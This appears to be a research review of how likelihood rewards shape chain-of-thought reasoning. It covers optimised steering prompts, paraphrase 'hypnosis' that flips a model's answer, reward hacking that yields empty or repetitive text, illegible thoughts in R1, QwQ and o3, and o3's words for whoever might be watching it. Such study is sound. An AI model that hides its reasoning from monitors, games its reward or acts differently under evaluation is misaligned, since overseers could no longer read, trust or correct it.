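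The prompts for Wikipedia sentences often contained "wiki", a word that never appeared in the targets. It seems to keep its ordinary association, since a text labelled "wiki" is likely to read like an encyclopaedia. Noisy meaning easily explains this, but the word steers the model towards a style and supplies none of the facts in the sentence.

Unreadable prompts could also make a target text more likely than an instruction that contained the whole text. For LLaMA-2-7B and the Wikipedia sentences, the average loss per token was 0.6 nats after the optimised prompts, compared with 1.9 after "Repeat this sentence:" followed by the sentence. A likely reason is that the chat model tended to begin its reply with a polite introduction, which made the target's first words improbable. For Vicuna-7B, the plain instruction did better, at 0.09 nats compared with 0.26. So even when the prompt already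 contains the answer, a string may still be able to raise the answer's likelihood by controlling how the reply begins.

### Compressed reasoning or none

If thoughts became unreadable and worked by a different mechanism from readable ones, they would contain no reasoning to recover. Such a thought about the question of 17 crates of 24 apples might make "408" more likely, but no translation of it would yield the partial products 340 and 68. Either the model would have done the multiplication internally, or the string would only have made a guess more likely.

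If the model instead read its thoughts as noisy text, a garbled thought such as "340 ;; crate 68 sum" might still contain working that a reader could recover. Duan and colleagues' strings show that this is possible, with some loss of accuracy. When they asked for translations back into plain English, 66% of the word problems matched the originals exactly. But their search optimised the strings for reconstruction. A likelihood reward only requires that the scoring model can use the thought, so a shorthand that developed under it might be harder for anyone else to decode.

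A garbled string can carry some meaning without containing any reasoning. AutoPrompt's string for sports positions included "played" and "defensive", but it mostly made BERT more likely to predict "midfielder". A developer who decoded a garbled thought might likewise find only a topic, a format or a hint at the most common answer.

On balance, noisy meaning explains more of the behaviour of these strings. Keywords survive, some edits have sensible effects, and deleting or moving tokens affects ordinary prompts in similar ways. The unusual internal activity is roughly what unusual input should cause, and blocking its most distinctive features did no special harm. But none of the studies explains what the fillers contribute, or why small changes often break a string. A single string could also work in both ways, with keywords setting the topic and odd tokens pushing the model towards a particular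 reply.

### Readable text that steers

Readable text can also steer a model. *Model Hypnosis* (Boix-Adsera and Tessler, 2026) combined many small, readable cues unrelated to the question. In one example, Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, read a six-sentence story about a walk and then a moral question. With the original story, it answered "no" with 94% probability. After the researchers reworded the sentences without changing their meaning, it answered "yes" with 99.93% probability.

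To find the wording, they tried thousands of random combinations of paraphrases and fitted a simple model to the results:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})} \approx \beta_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{L} \beta_i(s_i)$$

Here $s_i$ is the wording chosen for sentence $i$, and $\beta_i(s_i)$ is its estimated effect. Each effect is small, but they add up, so choosing wordings that all favour the same answer can make it nearly certain. Typing errors, irrelevant technical data and lists of animals worked in the same way. This happened in many model families, including reasoning models, and wording chosen for one model often influenced others in the same direction. The formula typically explained about three-quarters of the variation between prompts in the experiments.

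In the example with the story, the log-odds of "yes" rose by about 10 nats, or 1.7 per sentence. If "yes" initially had the remaining 6%, its log-probability rose by

$$\ln \frac{0.9993}{0.06} \approx 2.8 \text{ nats}$$

This is about as much as the correct working gained over the vague remark in the invented crates example. The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of steering, because Boix-Adsera and Tessler asked questions without an agreed answer, such as whether the model prefers 5 or 7, or whether it is conscious. Irrelevant wording would probably have less influence on a question the model can answer confidently.

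Training could reach such wording much more easily than gibberish. Suppose a reference model assigns equal probability to ten phrasings of each of the six sentences. Always choosing the same phrasing for each sentence then produces a KL divergence of $6 \ln 10 \approx 14$ nats, compared with about 62 for a typical unreadable string from RLPrompt. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the penalties are 1.4 and 6.2 nats of reward. A gain of 2.8 nats would outweigh the first penalty but not the second.

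Sampling would also be little obstacle, because each useful phrasing would turn up in about one thought in ten. The effects add up, so training could reinforce each phrasing separately instead of waiting for all six to appear together. As with any steering string, the model would still need either a correct guess at the answer or a set of questions where one answer is much more common than the others. The resulting thought could be fluent, so a fluency constraint would not prevent it.

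## What thoughts look like after training on likelihood rewards

Only training runs can show whether a likelihood reward leads a model to write the kind of strings that prompt searches find. Kwiatkowski and colleagues published a broad comparison of such runs in February 2026. They trained two chat models with 3 billion parameters, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, on two datasets with short answers and two with long ones. The thoughts persisted with short answers but almost disappeared with long ones.

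### How the runs worked

The short answers come from MATH, which has about 7,000 training problems in mathematics, and DeepScaleR, which has about 39,000. The long answers come from Alpaca, the instruction collection that supplied the prompts for the evil twins, and NuminaProof, a set of theorems with written proofs. Alpaca and NuminaProof each have about 50,000 training examples.

On each dataset, the researchers tried the log-probability, its per-token average, the plain probability and the average token probability. They also tried JEPO, a reward that Tang and colleagues introduced in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025). JEPO scores a whole group of thoughts at once:

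$$R(z_1, \dots, z_G) = \log \frac{1}{G} \sum_{i=1}^{G} P(a^* \mid q, z_i)$$

Each thought gets credit for how much it changes the target's likelihood, so a thought that raises it far more than the others do gets most of the credit.

For comparison, some runs used the right-or-wrong reward, and others fine-tuned the model to write the target straight after the question, with no thought. In every likelihood run, the model in training was also the scoring model, and the supervised term trained it directly on the target.

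The prompt instructs the model to put its thinking and its answer between separate pairs of markers. In the likelihood runs, the program cuts the text off where the answer begins and inserts the reference answer. Only the right-or-wrong reward depends on format. It is 100 for a correct answer, 10 for a wrong answer in the right format, and 0 if the program can't find an answer.

### Thoughts before short answers

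These are the results for Llama on MATH, with 32 thoughts per question. Greedy accuracy is the model's score when it always picks the most likely next token, and sampled accuracy is its score when it draws each token at random according to its predicted probabilities.

| Training | Greedy accuracy (%) | Sampled accuracy (%) | Perplexity of the answer | Thought length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
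| None | 17.1 | 10.8 | 67.3 | 327 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 42.7 | 41.4 | 13.9 | 321 |
| Log-probability | 43.3 | 34.7 | 2.2 | 299 |
| Plain probability | 44.2 | 41.4 | 7.1 | 314 |
| Average token probability | 44.0 | 38.4 | 3.0 | 320 |
| Fine-tuning without thoughts | 14.4 | 10.0 | 2.6 | 5 |

The log-probability reward matched the right-or-wrong reward on greedy accuracy and gave the correct answer a much lower perplexity. Results were similar for the other combinations of model and dataset. With only four thoughts per question, Llama's greedy accuracy on MATH was slightly lower with the log-probability reward (40.6% against 42.1%), but repeated runs varied by more than that.

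Models trained on the log-probability reach low perplexity mostly by keeping some probability on every plausible answer, because the logarithm heavily penalises confident mistakes. They do worse when they have to sample an answer, since they sometimes draw a wrong one.

Before training, Llama gave the answers an average log-probability of −4.21 nats per token. Fine-tuning without thoughts raised this to −0.97, and training with the log-probability reward raised it to −0.79. So about 95% of the improvement didn't require thoughts, presumably because the model could learn how the dataset words its answers. The remaining 0.18 nats came with a threefold increase in greedy accuracy. Likelihood is therefore a poor measure of how much reasoning has taken place, since a small part of the gain can reflect nearly all the reasoning.

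The accuracy figures rule out the simplest kind of steering as the whole explanation. A string that has the same effect after every question can't supply the answer 12 to one question and 7/3 to another. The thoughts must have contained working specific to each question, or at least given the model extra tokens over which to calculate internally. On MATH, Llama's thoughts stayed about as long as before, while Qwen's grew from 222 to 381 tokens. On DeepScaleR, Llama's grew from 355 to 437 tokens and Qwen's from 218 to 533.

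None of this shows whether a person could read the thoughts. Either ordinary written reasoning or a dense private shorthand could produce these scores, and the paper and its appendices contain no sample thoughts. The researchers also didn't report the perplexity of the thoughts themselves, which would have shown whether the text was drifting from ordinary language.

They did report a measure of how much the choice of thought matters. If the program averages the target's probability over 32 thoughts before taking the logarithm, the score rises whenever some thoughts help more than others. For Llama on MATH, the score rose from −1.97 to −1.32 with the plain-probability reward, but only from −0.79 to −0.68 with the log-probability reward. So after log-probability training, the prediction depended less on which thought the model wrote. The thoughts may have become more consistent, or the model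 may have become more cautious whichever thought it wrote.

### Thoughts before long answers

With long answers, the same reward almost eliminated the thoughts:

| Model and dataset | Thought length before (tokens) | Thought length after (tokens) | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Perplexity, fine-tuning without thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, NuminaProof | 474 | 9.1 | 3.62 | 3.04 | 3.04 |
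| Qwen, NuminaProof | 226 | 5.3 | 3.27 | 2.77 | 2.77 |
| Llama, Alpaca | 134 | 14.2 | 3.85 | 2.56 | 2.56 |
| Qwen, Alpaca | 84 | 16.7 | 4.04 | 2.44 | 2.44 |

The lengths include the formatting markers, so models fine-tuned without thoughts are recorded as having a thought length of 5 tokens. After training, Llama wrote about four tokens of actual thought before a proof, and Qwen wrote almost none. Both had effectively become like the models fine-tuned without thoughts, and they predicted the answers no better than those models did.

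Rewarding the plain probability left the thoughts before proofs at nearly their original length, but only because the model learned nothing from it. Llama initially gave a 500-token proof a probability of about $10^{-280}$, so the reward was practically zero. The average token probability doesn't vanish for long texts, and rewarding it shortened the thoughts to between 9 and 15 tokens. The collapse therefore also happens without a logarithm in the reward.

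### Why the thoughts shrank

To find the cause, Kwiatkowski and colleagues sampled 1,000 thoughts for each of 100 questions from Llama before its training. Among thoughts about the same proof, the target tended to be less likely after longer thoughts. Across all the proofs pooled together, length and likelihood had a slightly positive correlation, but this has little influence on training because each update compares a thought only with others about the same question. Rewarding likelihood from this starting point will therefore train the model to write shorter thoughts.

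The original models also gave the correct answer a lower perplexity when it came straight after the question than when it followed a thought they had generated. Thoughts made the correct answer less likely even before training, so the emptiest thoughts did the least harm.

The same pressure existed on MATH, where the log-probability reward made thoughts shorter at first, but their length later recovered. With the plain probability, the correlation within each MATH question was slightly positive, and the thoughts didn't shorten at first.

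The researchers can't fully explain why thoughts recovered when they came before short answers but not when they came before proofs. One of their suggestions is that it takes more training to identify which parts of a long thought are useful, so short thoughts do better at first and long ones catch up later. They note that this doesn't explain why the plain probability caused no dip on MATH, and that it implies forcing the model to keep its thoughts long should have helped.

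They also suggest that a long answer gives the model time to reason inside its layers while it processes the answer. The program's scoring method contributes too, because the scoring model has already read all the correct earlier lines of a proof when it predicts the next one. Those lines supply the working, so a thought can help mainly with the proof's few unexpected steps. A short answer such as "408" has no earlier lines, so the model has to do the calculation before the answer and can write it down only in the thought.

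### Attempts to keep the thoughts

A stronger KL penalty kept the thoughts long, but the correct answers became less likely. So did a penalty on short thoughts, which subtracted a fixed amount for every token below a threshold $l_0$:

$$R_{\text{length}}(z) = r \cdot \min(|z| - l_0,\ 0)$$

The researchers tried thresholds from 100 to 500 tokens and set $r$ so that the penalty would roughly cancel the reward the model had gained by shortening its thoughts early in training. In both cases, the settings that preserved more of the thought reduced likelihood more.

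The researchers also tried getting the model used to thoughts before applying the likelihood rewards. They had the original model write a fixed collection of thoughts, then trained it to predict the reference answers after them without changing how it wrote thoughts. When they then applied the rewards to Llama on the proofs, the thoughts settled at roughly 100 to 200 tokens, but the proofs were still only as likely as after fine-tuning without thoughts.

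More training might change this. Kwiatkowski and colleagues note that Tang and colleagues trained for about ten times as long, with larger batches and a lower learning rate, and that JEPO eventually did better than fine-tuning on long answers. Thoughts can therefore come to raise the likelihood of a long text, but the result doesn't show whether they do so by reasoning or by steering.

Thoughts can improve long texts by measures other than likelihood. In *OPERA*, Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2026) replaced Qwen3-8B's thoughts with those of stronger models and let it write its response from there. Its score on a creative-writing test rose from 25.7 to between 26.3 and 31.8, depending on which model supplied the thoughts. But such a test can reward any good story, whereas a likelihood reward depends on the probability of one particular text. Good planning may do little to predict the exact words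 another writer chose.

### What the collapse implies about steering

If a few well-chosen tokens could easily have made a long answer more likely, the reward would have favoured them. The main runs with long answers had no KL penalty to discourage such tokens, and even Llama's remaining four tokens could have held most of an RLPrompt string. But the tokens that remained did not measurably raise the likelihood. Compared with fine-tuning without thoughts, the log-probability reward changed it by +0.0003, −0.0002, −0.0016 and +0.0002 nats per token across the four combinations in the table.

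These differences are tiny compared with those that prompt search can produce. Melamed and colleagues found a string about the problems of AI that beat its readable paraphrase by about 0.05 nats per token, assuming the documents were 200 tokens long. A steering string with even a tenth of that effect would have stood out here.

JEPO came closest to an exception. With Llama on the proofs, its thoughts were 34 tokens long after training, and its likelihood was 0.0023 nats per token higher than fine-tuning's, or about 1.2 nats over a 500-token proof. In the other three combinations, JEPO did worse than fine-tuning by 0.005 to 0.007 nats per token, so the small gain is probably chance.

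The case against steering is weaker because the scoring model was learning from the targets throughout, so it could absorb any general shift towards the style of a proof or a helpful reply. Fine-tuning without thoughts could absorb the same shift, so the equal scores show only that thoughts added nothing beyond what the weights could learn. A frozen scoring model would not have learned the style of the proofs, and a string that signalled this style might have been useful to it.

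The collapse also cut short any search for useful strings. Each step covered 8 questions with four thoughts each, so at four tokens per thought, 1,000 steps would produce about 130,000 tokens of thought. A token with a probability of 1 in 254,000 would probably not appear. The runs with a penalty on short thoughts are a better test. At 300 tokens per thought, 1,000 steps would produce about 9.6 million tokens, so such a token would appear nearly 40 times, and common words and phrases far more often. Training still found nothing that made up for the harm the thoughts did.

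The runs are therefore good evidence that a model doesn't readily find steering text, readable or not, when the scoring model learns alongside it. They don't show what would happen with a much longer search or a frozen scoring model.

### Other runs compared

Like these runs, most published methods use the model being trained to score its own thoughts, including Quiet-STaR and Hatamizadeh and colleagues' RLP, which train on ordinary documents. But the methods differ in whether they train that model directly on the target. This matters because this supervised term is what lets the weights absorb a general shift.

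| Run | Scoring model | Direct training on the target | Restraints on the thought | Trouble reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwiatkowski and colleagues, short answers | Model in training | Yes | Weak KL penalty, markers | Early dip in length |
| Kwiatkowski and colleagues, long answers | Model in training | Yes | Markers only | Thoughts nearly empty |
| Yu and colleagues | Model in training | No | Markers, dropped around the thought for two model families | "Generation degradation" |
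| *GeneralThinker* | Model in training | No | KL penalty towards a frozen copy | Possible hints at the answer |
| Jiang and colleagues | Model's own probabilities | No | KL penalty, limit on reward for repeated reflection | Overthinking when the likelihood ranking is absent |

Kwiatkowski and colleagues also list NOVER and VR-CLI in this family. NOVER builds its reward from the perplexity of the reference answer. Gurung and Lapata (2025) use VR-CLI to train reasoning for long stories from unlabelled books. Fiction would be a natural place to look for steering, because reasoning can do less there to raise the likelihood.

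### Training without the supervised term

Yu and colleagues treat the reward as a fixed number in each update. The update raises the probability of a high-scoring thought and of the answer the model wrote after it, but it never trains the model to write the reference answer. *GeneralThinker* does the same. A steering string should be more likely to emerge under these conditions.

Even so, the training improved accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy on seven tests rose from 35.6% to 42.3% with Yu and colleagues' reward, and to 38.5% when fixed rules checked the answers. In *GeneralThinker*, a version of the method with only the log-probability reward averaged 36.4% on general questions, compared with 34.6% for a right-or-wrong reward and 31.2% before training. In mathematics and science, both rewards resulted in 31.5%.

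In these tests, the model has to write its own answer after its thought. A string that only made a common answer or format more likely would help little, so much of what the models learned was presumably useful thinking. The scores don't rule out some steering text alongside the useful part, and they don't measure how readable the thoughts were.

For the Gemma and Llama models, Yu and colleagues lowered the sampling temperature and removed the thinking part from the prompt's template "to prevent generation degradation". This hints at problems with the text, which could have been anything from repetition to gibberish. Since the remedy was to change the template and the temperature, the cause may have had nothing to do with the likelihood reward. But a lower temperature also makes unlikely tokens rarer, so it could have removed some of the evidence of how the reward affects thoughts.

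*GeneralThinker* adds a finer signal to the reward for the whole thought. For each token $z_t$ of the thought, the program compares how likely the token is for the current model when it has been told the answer with how likely it is for a frozen copy that hasn't:

$$\delta_t = \log P_\theta(z_t \mid q, a^*, z_{<t}) - \log P_0(z_t \mid q, z_{<t})$$

After rescaling, tokens with a high $\delta_t$ get more of the credit for a good thought. In the crates example, suppose the model has a 0.3 probability of writing "408" early in its thought if it knows the answer, and a 0.001 probability if it doesn't. The token would score 5.7 nats, whether or not any working led up to it. The paper acknowledges that the signal may track wording, formatting or cues that reveal the answer. Random fragments wouldn't benefit in the same way, because the model would assign them a low probability even if it knew the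 answer, so copying the answer is the likelier fault.

With no limits on this correction, the KL divergence and the randomness of the model's choices fluctuated sharply, and average accuracy on general questions fell from 36.4% to 34.3%. Capping the extreme values and preventing them from reversing the direction of an update solved the problem, and average accuracy rose to 37.0%. Fewer than 5% of tokens needed the cap, so a small number of tokens with unusual scores can destabilise training.

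### Rewarding reflection

Jiang and colleagues designed OPERA for creative writing, where each prompt comes with a reference response. Their reward has two parts. The program ranks the 16 attempts in a group by how likely they make the reference response, and pays each attempt the share of the others that it beats. It also counts the steps in the thought that contain a phrase such as "wait" or "let me think" and raise the likelihood of the reference by any amount. If $k$ steps qualify, this part pays

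$$\tanh(k/2)$$

so the reward rises quickly at first and then levels off. One success earns 0.46, two earn 0.76 and four earn 0.96. The total gives this part a weight of 0.7 and the ranking a weight of 0.3.

Ignoring the size of each improvement is meant to stop the model from exploiting fluctuations in likelihood, but the model can still exploit them in another way. Suppose a step beginning with "wait" randomly raises or lowers the likelihood with equal probability. Eight such steps would still produce about four successes and earn nearly the full reward, even though they don't help on average. Because the reward levels off, a hundred empty reflections would earn little more than eight, but the model would still be rewarded for those eight.

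The results fit this concern. When the researchers removed the ranking and kept only the count, the score on one creative-writing test was 68.6, compared with 72.9 for the full reward and 71.9 before reinforcement learning. They suspect that the count alone encourages superficial overthinking, though text of that kind would still be readable.

They also argue that a model can't earn the ranking reward by babbling in its thoughts, because babble that doesn't make the reference more likely will lose to other attempts. Such babble would lose, but the argument assumes that babble can't make the reference more likely, and optimised prompts show that it can.

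OPERA's setup makes such babble unlikely for other reasons. Before the reinforcement learning, the model learned from 20,000 examples of thinking. To make them, the program generated several continuations whenever the text reached a reflective phrase and kept the one with the lowest perplexity, so the model started from especially predictable text. The reinforcement learning then lasted only 26 steps, with about 27,000 attempts, which left little time for odd tokens to become common or for wording to drift.

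These studies mainly report accuracy, likelihood, length and the judged quality of the final response. Thoughts that are effective but unreadable could do well on all four. The perplexity of the thoughts under the original model, or a few dozen thoughts printed in full from the beginning and end of each run, would be much more informative about readability and easy to report.

### Rewarding the likelihood of the response itself

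Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) report in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* that a model's text got clearly worse when training included a likelihood bonus. They trained models to follow instructions with constraints that a program can check, such as using an emoji at the end of every sentence. Rewarding models only for meeting the constraints produced empty answers. One model replied "config" when asked to explain a piece of code without repeating any word more than five times.

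To preserve the content, the researchers added a bonus based on how likely a frozen copy of the original model found the response $y$ when it saw only the request $x$, without the constraints:

$$0.1 \times \exp\left(\frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P_0(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

The results for Qwen3-1.7B, with quality on a scale from 1 to 10 as judged by another language model, were:

| Reward | Constraints met (%) | Quality | Log-probability per token (nats) | Length (tokens) |
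|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 22.2 | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Constraints only | 41.4 | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Constraints and likelihood bonus | 36.8 | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| Constraints and limited bonus | 28.8 | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |

With the bonus, the responses became long and repetitive. Only 18% of the pairs of neighbouring tokens in a response were distinct, compared with 71% before training. The reward for constraints had already reduced quality from 3.98 to 2.16, so the bonus accounts for only part of the fall to 1.91. The bonus changed the bad answers from a few evasive words to pages of repetition.

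Repetition increases the bonus because the bonus uses the average log-probability per token, and a phrase that has already appeared several times is easy to predict. If a typical 485-token response kept its original average of −1.50 nats per token, adding 1,192 tokens at −0.35 nats each would raise the average to −0.68. The total log-probability would fall from about −730 to −1,140, so a bonus based on the total would have discouraged the padding, but it would have favoured very short answers.

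Unlike Yoon and colleagues' bonus, a likelihood reward for thoughts scores a fixed target, which the model can neither rewrite nor lengthen, and does not depend on how predictable the thought is. Repeating a phrase in the thought does not raise the reward unless it makes the target more likely. The bonus also produced highly predictable text, with a perplexity of about 2, whereas the unreadable prompts from RLPrompt averaged 254,000. Yoon and colleagues' result is therefore not evidence that likelihood rewards for thoughts lead to gibberish.

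It does show that a small reward can have a large effect. The bonus could never exceed 0.1, and its typical value rose only from about 0.02 to 0.05, while meeting all the constraints was worth 1. But when every response in a group meets the constraints equally well, only the bonus separates their rewards, and GRPO enlarges the difference. Over four passes through 95,000 prompts, with eight responses to each, that was enough to transform the text. A steering string with a small but reliable benefit could become more common in the same way, if the model wrote it often enough.

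The experiment is also a warning for developers who want to keep thoughts readable. An obvious way to keep thoughts fluent is to reward them for their average likelihood under the original model, which is almost exactly this bonus applied to a different text. Optimising for it too hard could replace one kind of useless thought with another. Yoon and colleagues avoided the problem by giving a fixed bonus only when the likelihood fell within a range. For each prompt, they set the range's limits using two responses from the original model, one written with the constraints and one without. When they removed the upper limit, quality fell to 3.51 and the average length rose to 780 tokens.

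Strengthening the KL penalty worked less well. At a weight of 0.05, quality stayed at 3.98, but the share of constraints met rose by less than one percentage point. As with the long proofs, the model gained little from training when the penalty was strong enough to preserve the text.

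## Unreadable reasoning in models rewarded for correct answers

Developers have trained many large models on right-or-wrong rewards, and the thoughts of several are public. For short answers, this reward agrees on average with the plain-probability reward, so these thoughts are indirect evidence about likelihood rewards. Some of the thoughts contain unreadable passages.

### Fourteen models on hard science questions

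Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, gave 14 models very hard science questions from GPQA-Diamond, without the usual multiple-choice options. Ten were reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to think at length before they answer: R1 and R1-Zero from DeepSeek, QwQ and Qwen3-235B from Alibaba, and six of Anthropic's Claude models. The other four were DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and two models trained to imitate R1.

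A program cut each thought into chunks of about 5,000 characters, and GPT-4o scored each chunk for illegibility, where 1 means clear text. One chunk of R1's thoughts about a chemistry question, which scored 5, includes "the benz Sibelius would have lost the D from C2", where the composer's name seems to have replaced the end of "benzyne". Another chunk, which scored 8, includes "Mom likes y'all base abstracts tot tern a and one".

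R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often wrote unreadable passages, while the Claude models mostly stayed readable. Figures quoted in the discussion under *The unintelligibility is ours*, a post on the same subject, give averages of 4.59 for R1-Zero, 4.30 for R1 and 3.78 for QwQ. All the models returned to normal prose for the final answer. Illegibility increased towards the end of a thought and on harder questions. DeepSeek trained both R1 and R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3, which almost never wrote unreadable text, so Jose concluded that reinforcement learning was probably the cause.

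The readability of the Claude models' thoughts is weak evidence about the reward's effect, because developers also influence thoughts in other ways. Participants in the same discussion report that Anthropic applied reinforcement learning directly to the thoughts of earlier Claude models, then used those thoughts to begin training later models. Jose notes that Alibaba fine-tuned Qwen3 on clean thoughts in two stages.

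### Gibberish from a faulty server

The results for R1 didn't hold up. Jose had used OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to companies hosting open models. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, a pseudonymous researcher called nostalgebraist ran the same code on the same 100 questions, three times each, with a different host:

| R1's host | Average illegibility | Correct (%) | Partly correct (%) | Incorrect (%) |
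|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targon (Jose's run) | 4.3 | 36.6 | 23.1 | 40.3 |
| Novita (repeat) | 2.3 | 40.5 | 30.8 | 28.8 |

No thought in the repeat scored above 5. On questions where the original thoughts averaged 7 or more, 78% of the original answers were wrong, compared with 48% in the repeat. Nostalgebraist suspects that a badly configured server makes R1 start producing nearly random tokens. Jose replied that the evidence was convincing and that faulty set-ups had contaminated his results.

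*What counts as illegible reasoning?* (2026) describes another attempt that found no gibberish from R1. QwQ's illegible thoughts did reappear, but grading models disagreed about how illegible they were. GPT-4o tended to rate thoughts as more illegible if they backtracked or contained a lot of Chinese, although a second model judged almost all of a sample of the passages with Chinese coherent in context. Some of QwQ's measured illegibility is therefore bilingual reasoning or changes of mind, which a suitable reader could follow.

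R1-Zero is harder to recheck because hosts no longer offer it. DeepSeek made readability an explicit goal when it developed R1 from R1-Zero, which suggests that its researchers found R1-Zero's thoughts hard to read.

### Why shortened thoughts did worse

The results of Jose's two further tests on QwQ seem to conflict. In one, Jose kept each thought only up to the first chunk that scored 6 or more, then had QwQ answer immediately. Wrong answers rose by 36%, which the paper's abstract reports as a 53% fall in accuracy. The two figures agree if QwQ got about 40% of the questions right with complete thoughts and 19% with shortened ones, and all other answers counted as wrong.

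In the other test, QwQ answered each question 100 times, and Jose measured the correlation between a thought's legibility and whether its answer was right. The correlation averaged 0.061 across questions, and a correlation of that size accounts for less than 0.4% of the variation in success. Some questions had a positive correlation and others a negative one, but with 100 samples, chance alone typically shifts a correlation by about 0.1.

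Both results could hold even if the gibberish did nothing. Suppose a model works on the question about 17 crates of 24 apples. It writes "17 × 20 = 340", then some gibberish, then "17 × 4 = 68, so 408". Cutting the thought where the gibberish starts removes the second product and the sum, so accuracy falls. But the complete thought is just as likely to reach the right answer as one with the same steps and no gibberish. One commenter raised this objection, and Jose answered that chunks of 500 characters gave similar results. With smaller chunks, the cut removes less of the readable text just before the gibberish, but it still removes everything after it.

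The results are also consistent with the gibberish helping the model, but no more than plain English would. Cutting the reasoning can also lower performance simply by putting the model in an unfamiliar situation. In the discussion of Jose's results, Caleb Biddulph describes a model that learned to decide on loan applications after writing thoughts he considers useless. When he made it answer immediately, its performance still fell from 99.5% to 81.3%.

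*What counts as illegible reasoning?* reports a test in which QwQ was given one of its own complete thoughts, with nothing cut, and then answered several times. Less legible thoughts led to more correct answers, but the effect disappeared after an adjustment for length. Longer thoughts seem to have helped, and they also tended to be less legible.

### Nonsense tokens at high temperature

*Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* (2026) reports deliberate attempts to produce unreadable thoughts. The work came from the autumn 2025 round of SPAR, a mentoring programme for AI safety research. The team used GRPO to train two small models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, to solve mathematics problems. Both models had already learned to imitate R1.

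The most effective method was to raise the sampling temperature, which controls how often the program draws unlikely tokens. At temperature $T$, it draws token $w$ with probability

$$P_T(w) = \frac{P(w)^{1/T}}{\sum_v P(v)^{1/T}}$$

Suppose the model gives a sensible token a probability of 0.9999 and spreads the other 0.0001 evenly over 150,000 odd tokens. At a temperature of 1, the program draws an odd token once in 10,000 times. At 1.5, it does so about once in ten. A high temperature therefore makes a fluent model much more likely to produce unreadable strings that it would otherwise rarely sample.

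At 1.5, the SPAR team also added an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping the choice of tokens unpredictable. In several runs on grade-school word problems, accuracy held steady or rose while the thoughts filled with nonsense. One problem asked how many weeks Carrie must babysit, at $80 a week, to buy an $800 phone if she trades in her old one for $240. The model's thought is full of programming terms and scraps of various scripts, but it also contains readable steps that are enough to reach the answer, "$800 - $240 = $560" and "$560 / $80 = 7 weeks".

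Without the bonus, or at a temperature of 1.3, these runs produced little or no nonsense. But when the team trained the smaller model on about 64,000 problems from a larger collection, nonsense appeared without the bonus. The model still wrote some when the team later sampled at a temperature of 1, so training had made the model itself more likely to produce nonsense. Much of the nonsense replaced expendable words, as in "FFFFFF need to find the total number of walnut trees after planting".

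The same odd tokens, including "Schedulers" and "Illuminate", turned up in separate runs with different random seeds. They may have been slightly more probable than other odd tokens in the starting model, or easier to ignore. But separate runs might also discover the same token if it steered the starting model in a useful way. The SPAR team judged from reading the transcripts that the tokens served no purpose, but didn't measure what happened without them.

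### Length budgets and rewards for distance

The team also hoped that short thoughts would force the 7-billion-parameter model to invent a shorthand. The further a response's length was from its token budget, the lower its reward. In a short run that mixed budgets of 10 and 500 tokens, responses with a 10-token budget still averaged about 270 tokens, and 86.5% of them were correct.

After about 30,000 problems with a budget of 50 tokens, the model had mostly stopped calculating. In one problem, A runs a 200-metre race in 18 seconds and beats B by 7 seconds, and the task is to find the distance between them. B needs 25 seconds for 200 metres, so B is 56 metres behind when A finishes. The model wrote "the result is 14 meters" twice in its thought and showed no calculation. Lowering the budget gradually worked little better. Responses averaged about 180 tokens, accuracy fell from a peak of 80%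 to 47%, and the text was still generally legible.

As in Kwiatkowski and colleagues' runs on long answers, pressure to shorten thoughts removed their content instead of condensing it. A larger model or a less strict reward might do better, because this reward penalised even small misses in length and training came to favour the right length over the right answer.

Forcing thoughts to stay long can also turn them into filler. A commenter on the SPAR report was training a model to forecast events, and its thoughts kept getting shorter because the task was too hard for reasoning to help. The commenter then penalised thoughts outside a range of 800 to 1,200 tokens, and the model began producing filler such as "Sony usually sells next year in a way now there's another generation". The logs are lost, so this is only an anecdote. But it is a plausible result of requiring words that don't help with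 the task, and a developer might see the same after setting a minimum length to stop thoughts collapsing under a likelihood reward.

Another experiment reversed the KL penalty, so that the models were rewarded for moving away from the reference model. They often solved the problem in plain English and then repeated a meaningless fragment hundreds of times. Adding junk at the end increases the distance without disrupting the reasoning, which is already complete. At a sampling temperature of 0.3, many of these runs stayed readable throughout.

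### Odd words in o3

The best-known unreadable thoughts come from o3, an OpenAI reasoning model released in 2025. One transcript that OpenAI published with Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, contains "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". These words are common in o3's thoughts. So is "overshadow", which appeared up to 60,000 times more often there than in ordinary web text, according to a measurement cited in the discussion of *The unintelligibility is ours*.

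OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) tracks a different group of words through part of o3's training, before any safety training. "Watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" became more frequent and increasingly referred to whoever or whatever might be judging the model. The researchers had to read many transcripts to notice this, because the sentences looked fairly normal. Training for capability changed how o3 used these words, but they still had meaning.

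A participant in the discussion who had worked on the o3 analyses attributes the repetitive nonsense largely to later safety training, in which OpenAI trained the model directly on written thoughts. Another participant replied that even the earlier o3 was much harder to read than other companies' models. They disagree about whether rewards for correct answers change a model's language unless a developer prevents it. Comparing companies' models can't settle this while so few companies explain how they train thoughts.

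### Possible reasons for the odd tokens

Other research has shown that training can produce encoded reasoning that still works, so the odd tokens could in principle be a useful code. "Watchers" is the best candidate, although it is closer to jargon than to a cipher, since a reader who has seen enough examples can understand it. QwQ's illegible thoughts did not succeed more often than its legible ones on the same question, as they should have if the gibberish were a better language for reasoning.

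The unreadable passages could instead be filler that gives the model more computation before it answers, since a transformer does a fixed amount of work for each token, even a meaningless one. This would explain why thoughts become less legible on harder questions and why the advantage of QwQ's illegible thoughts disappeared after the adjustment for length. But longer thoughts also contain more ordinary reasoning, which could explain the second result just as well.

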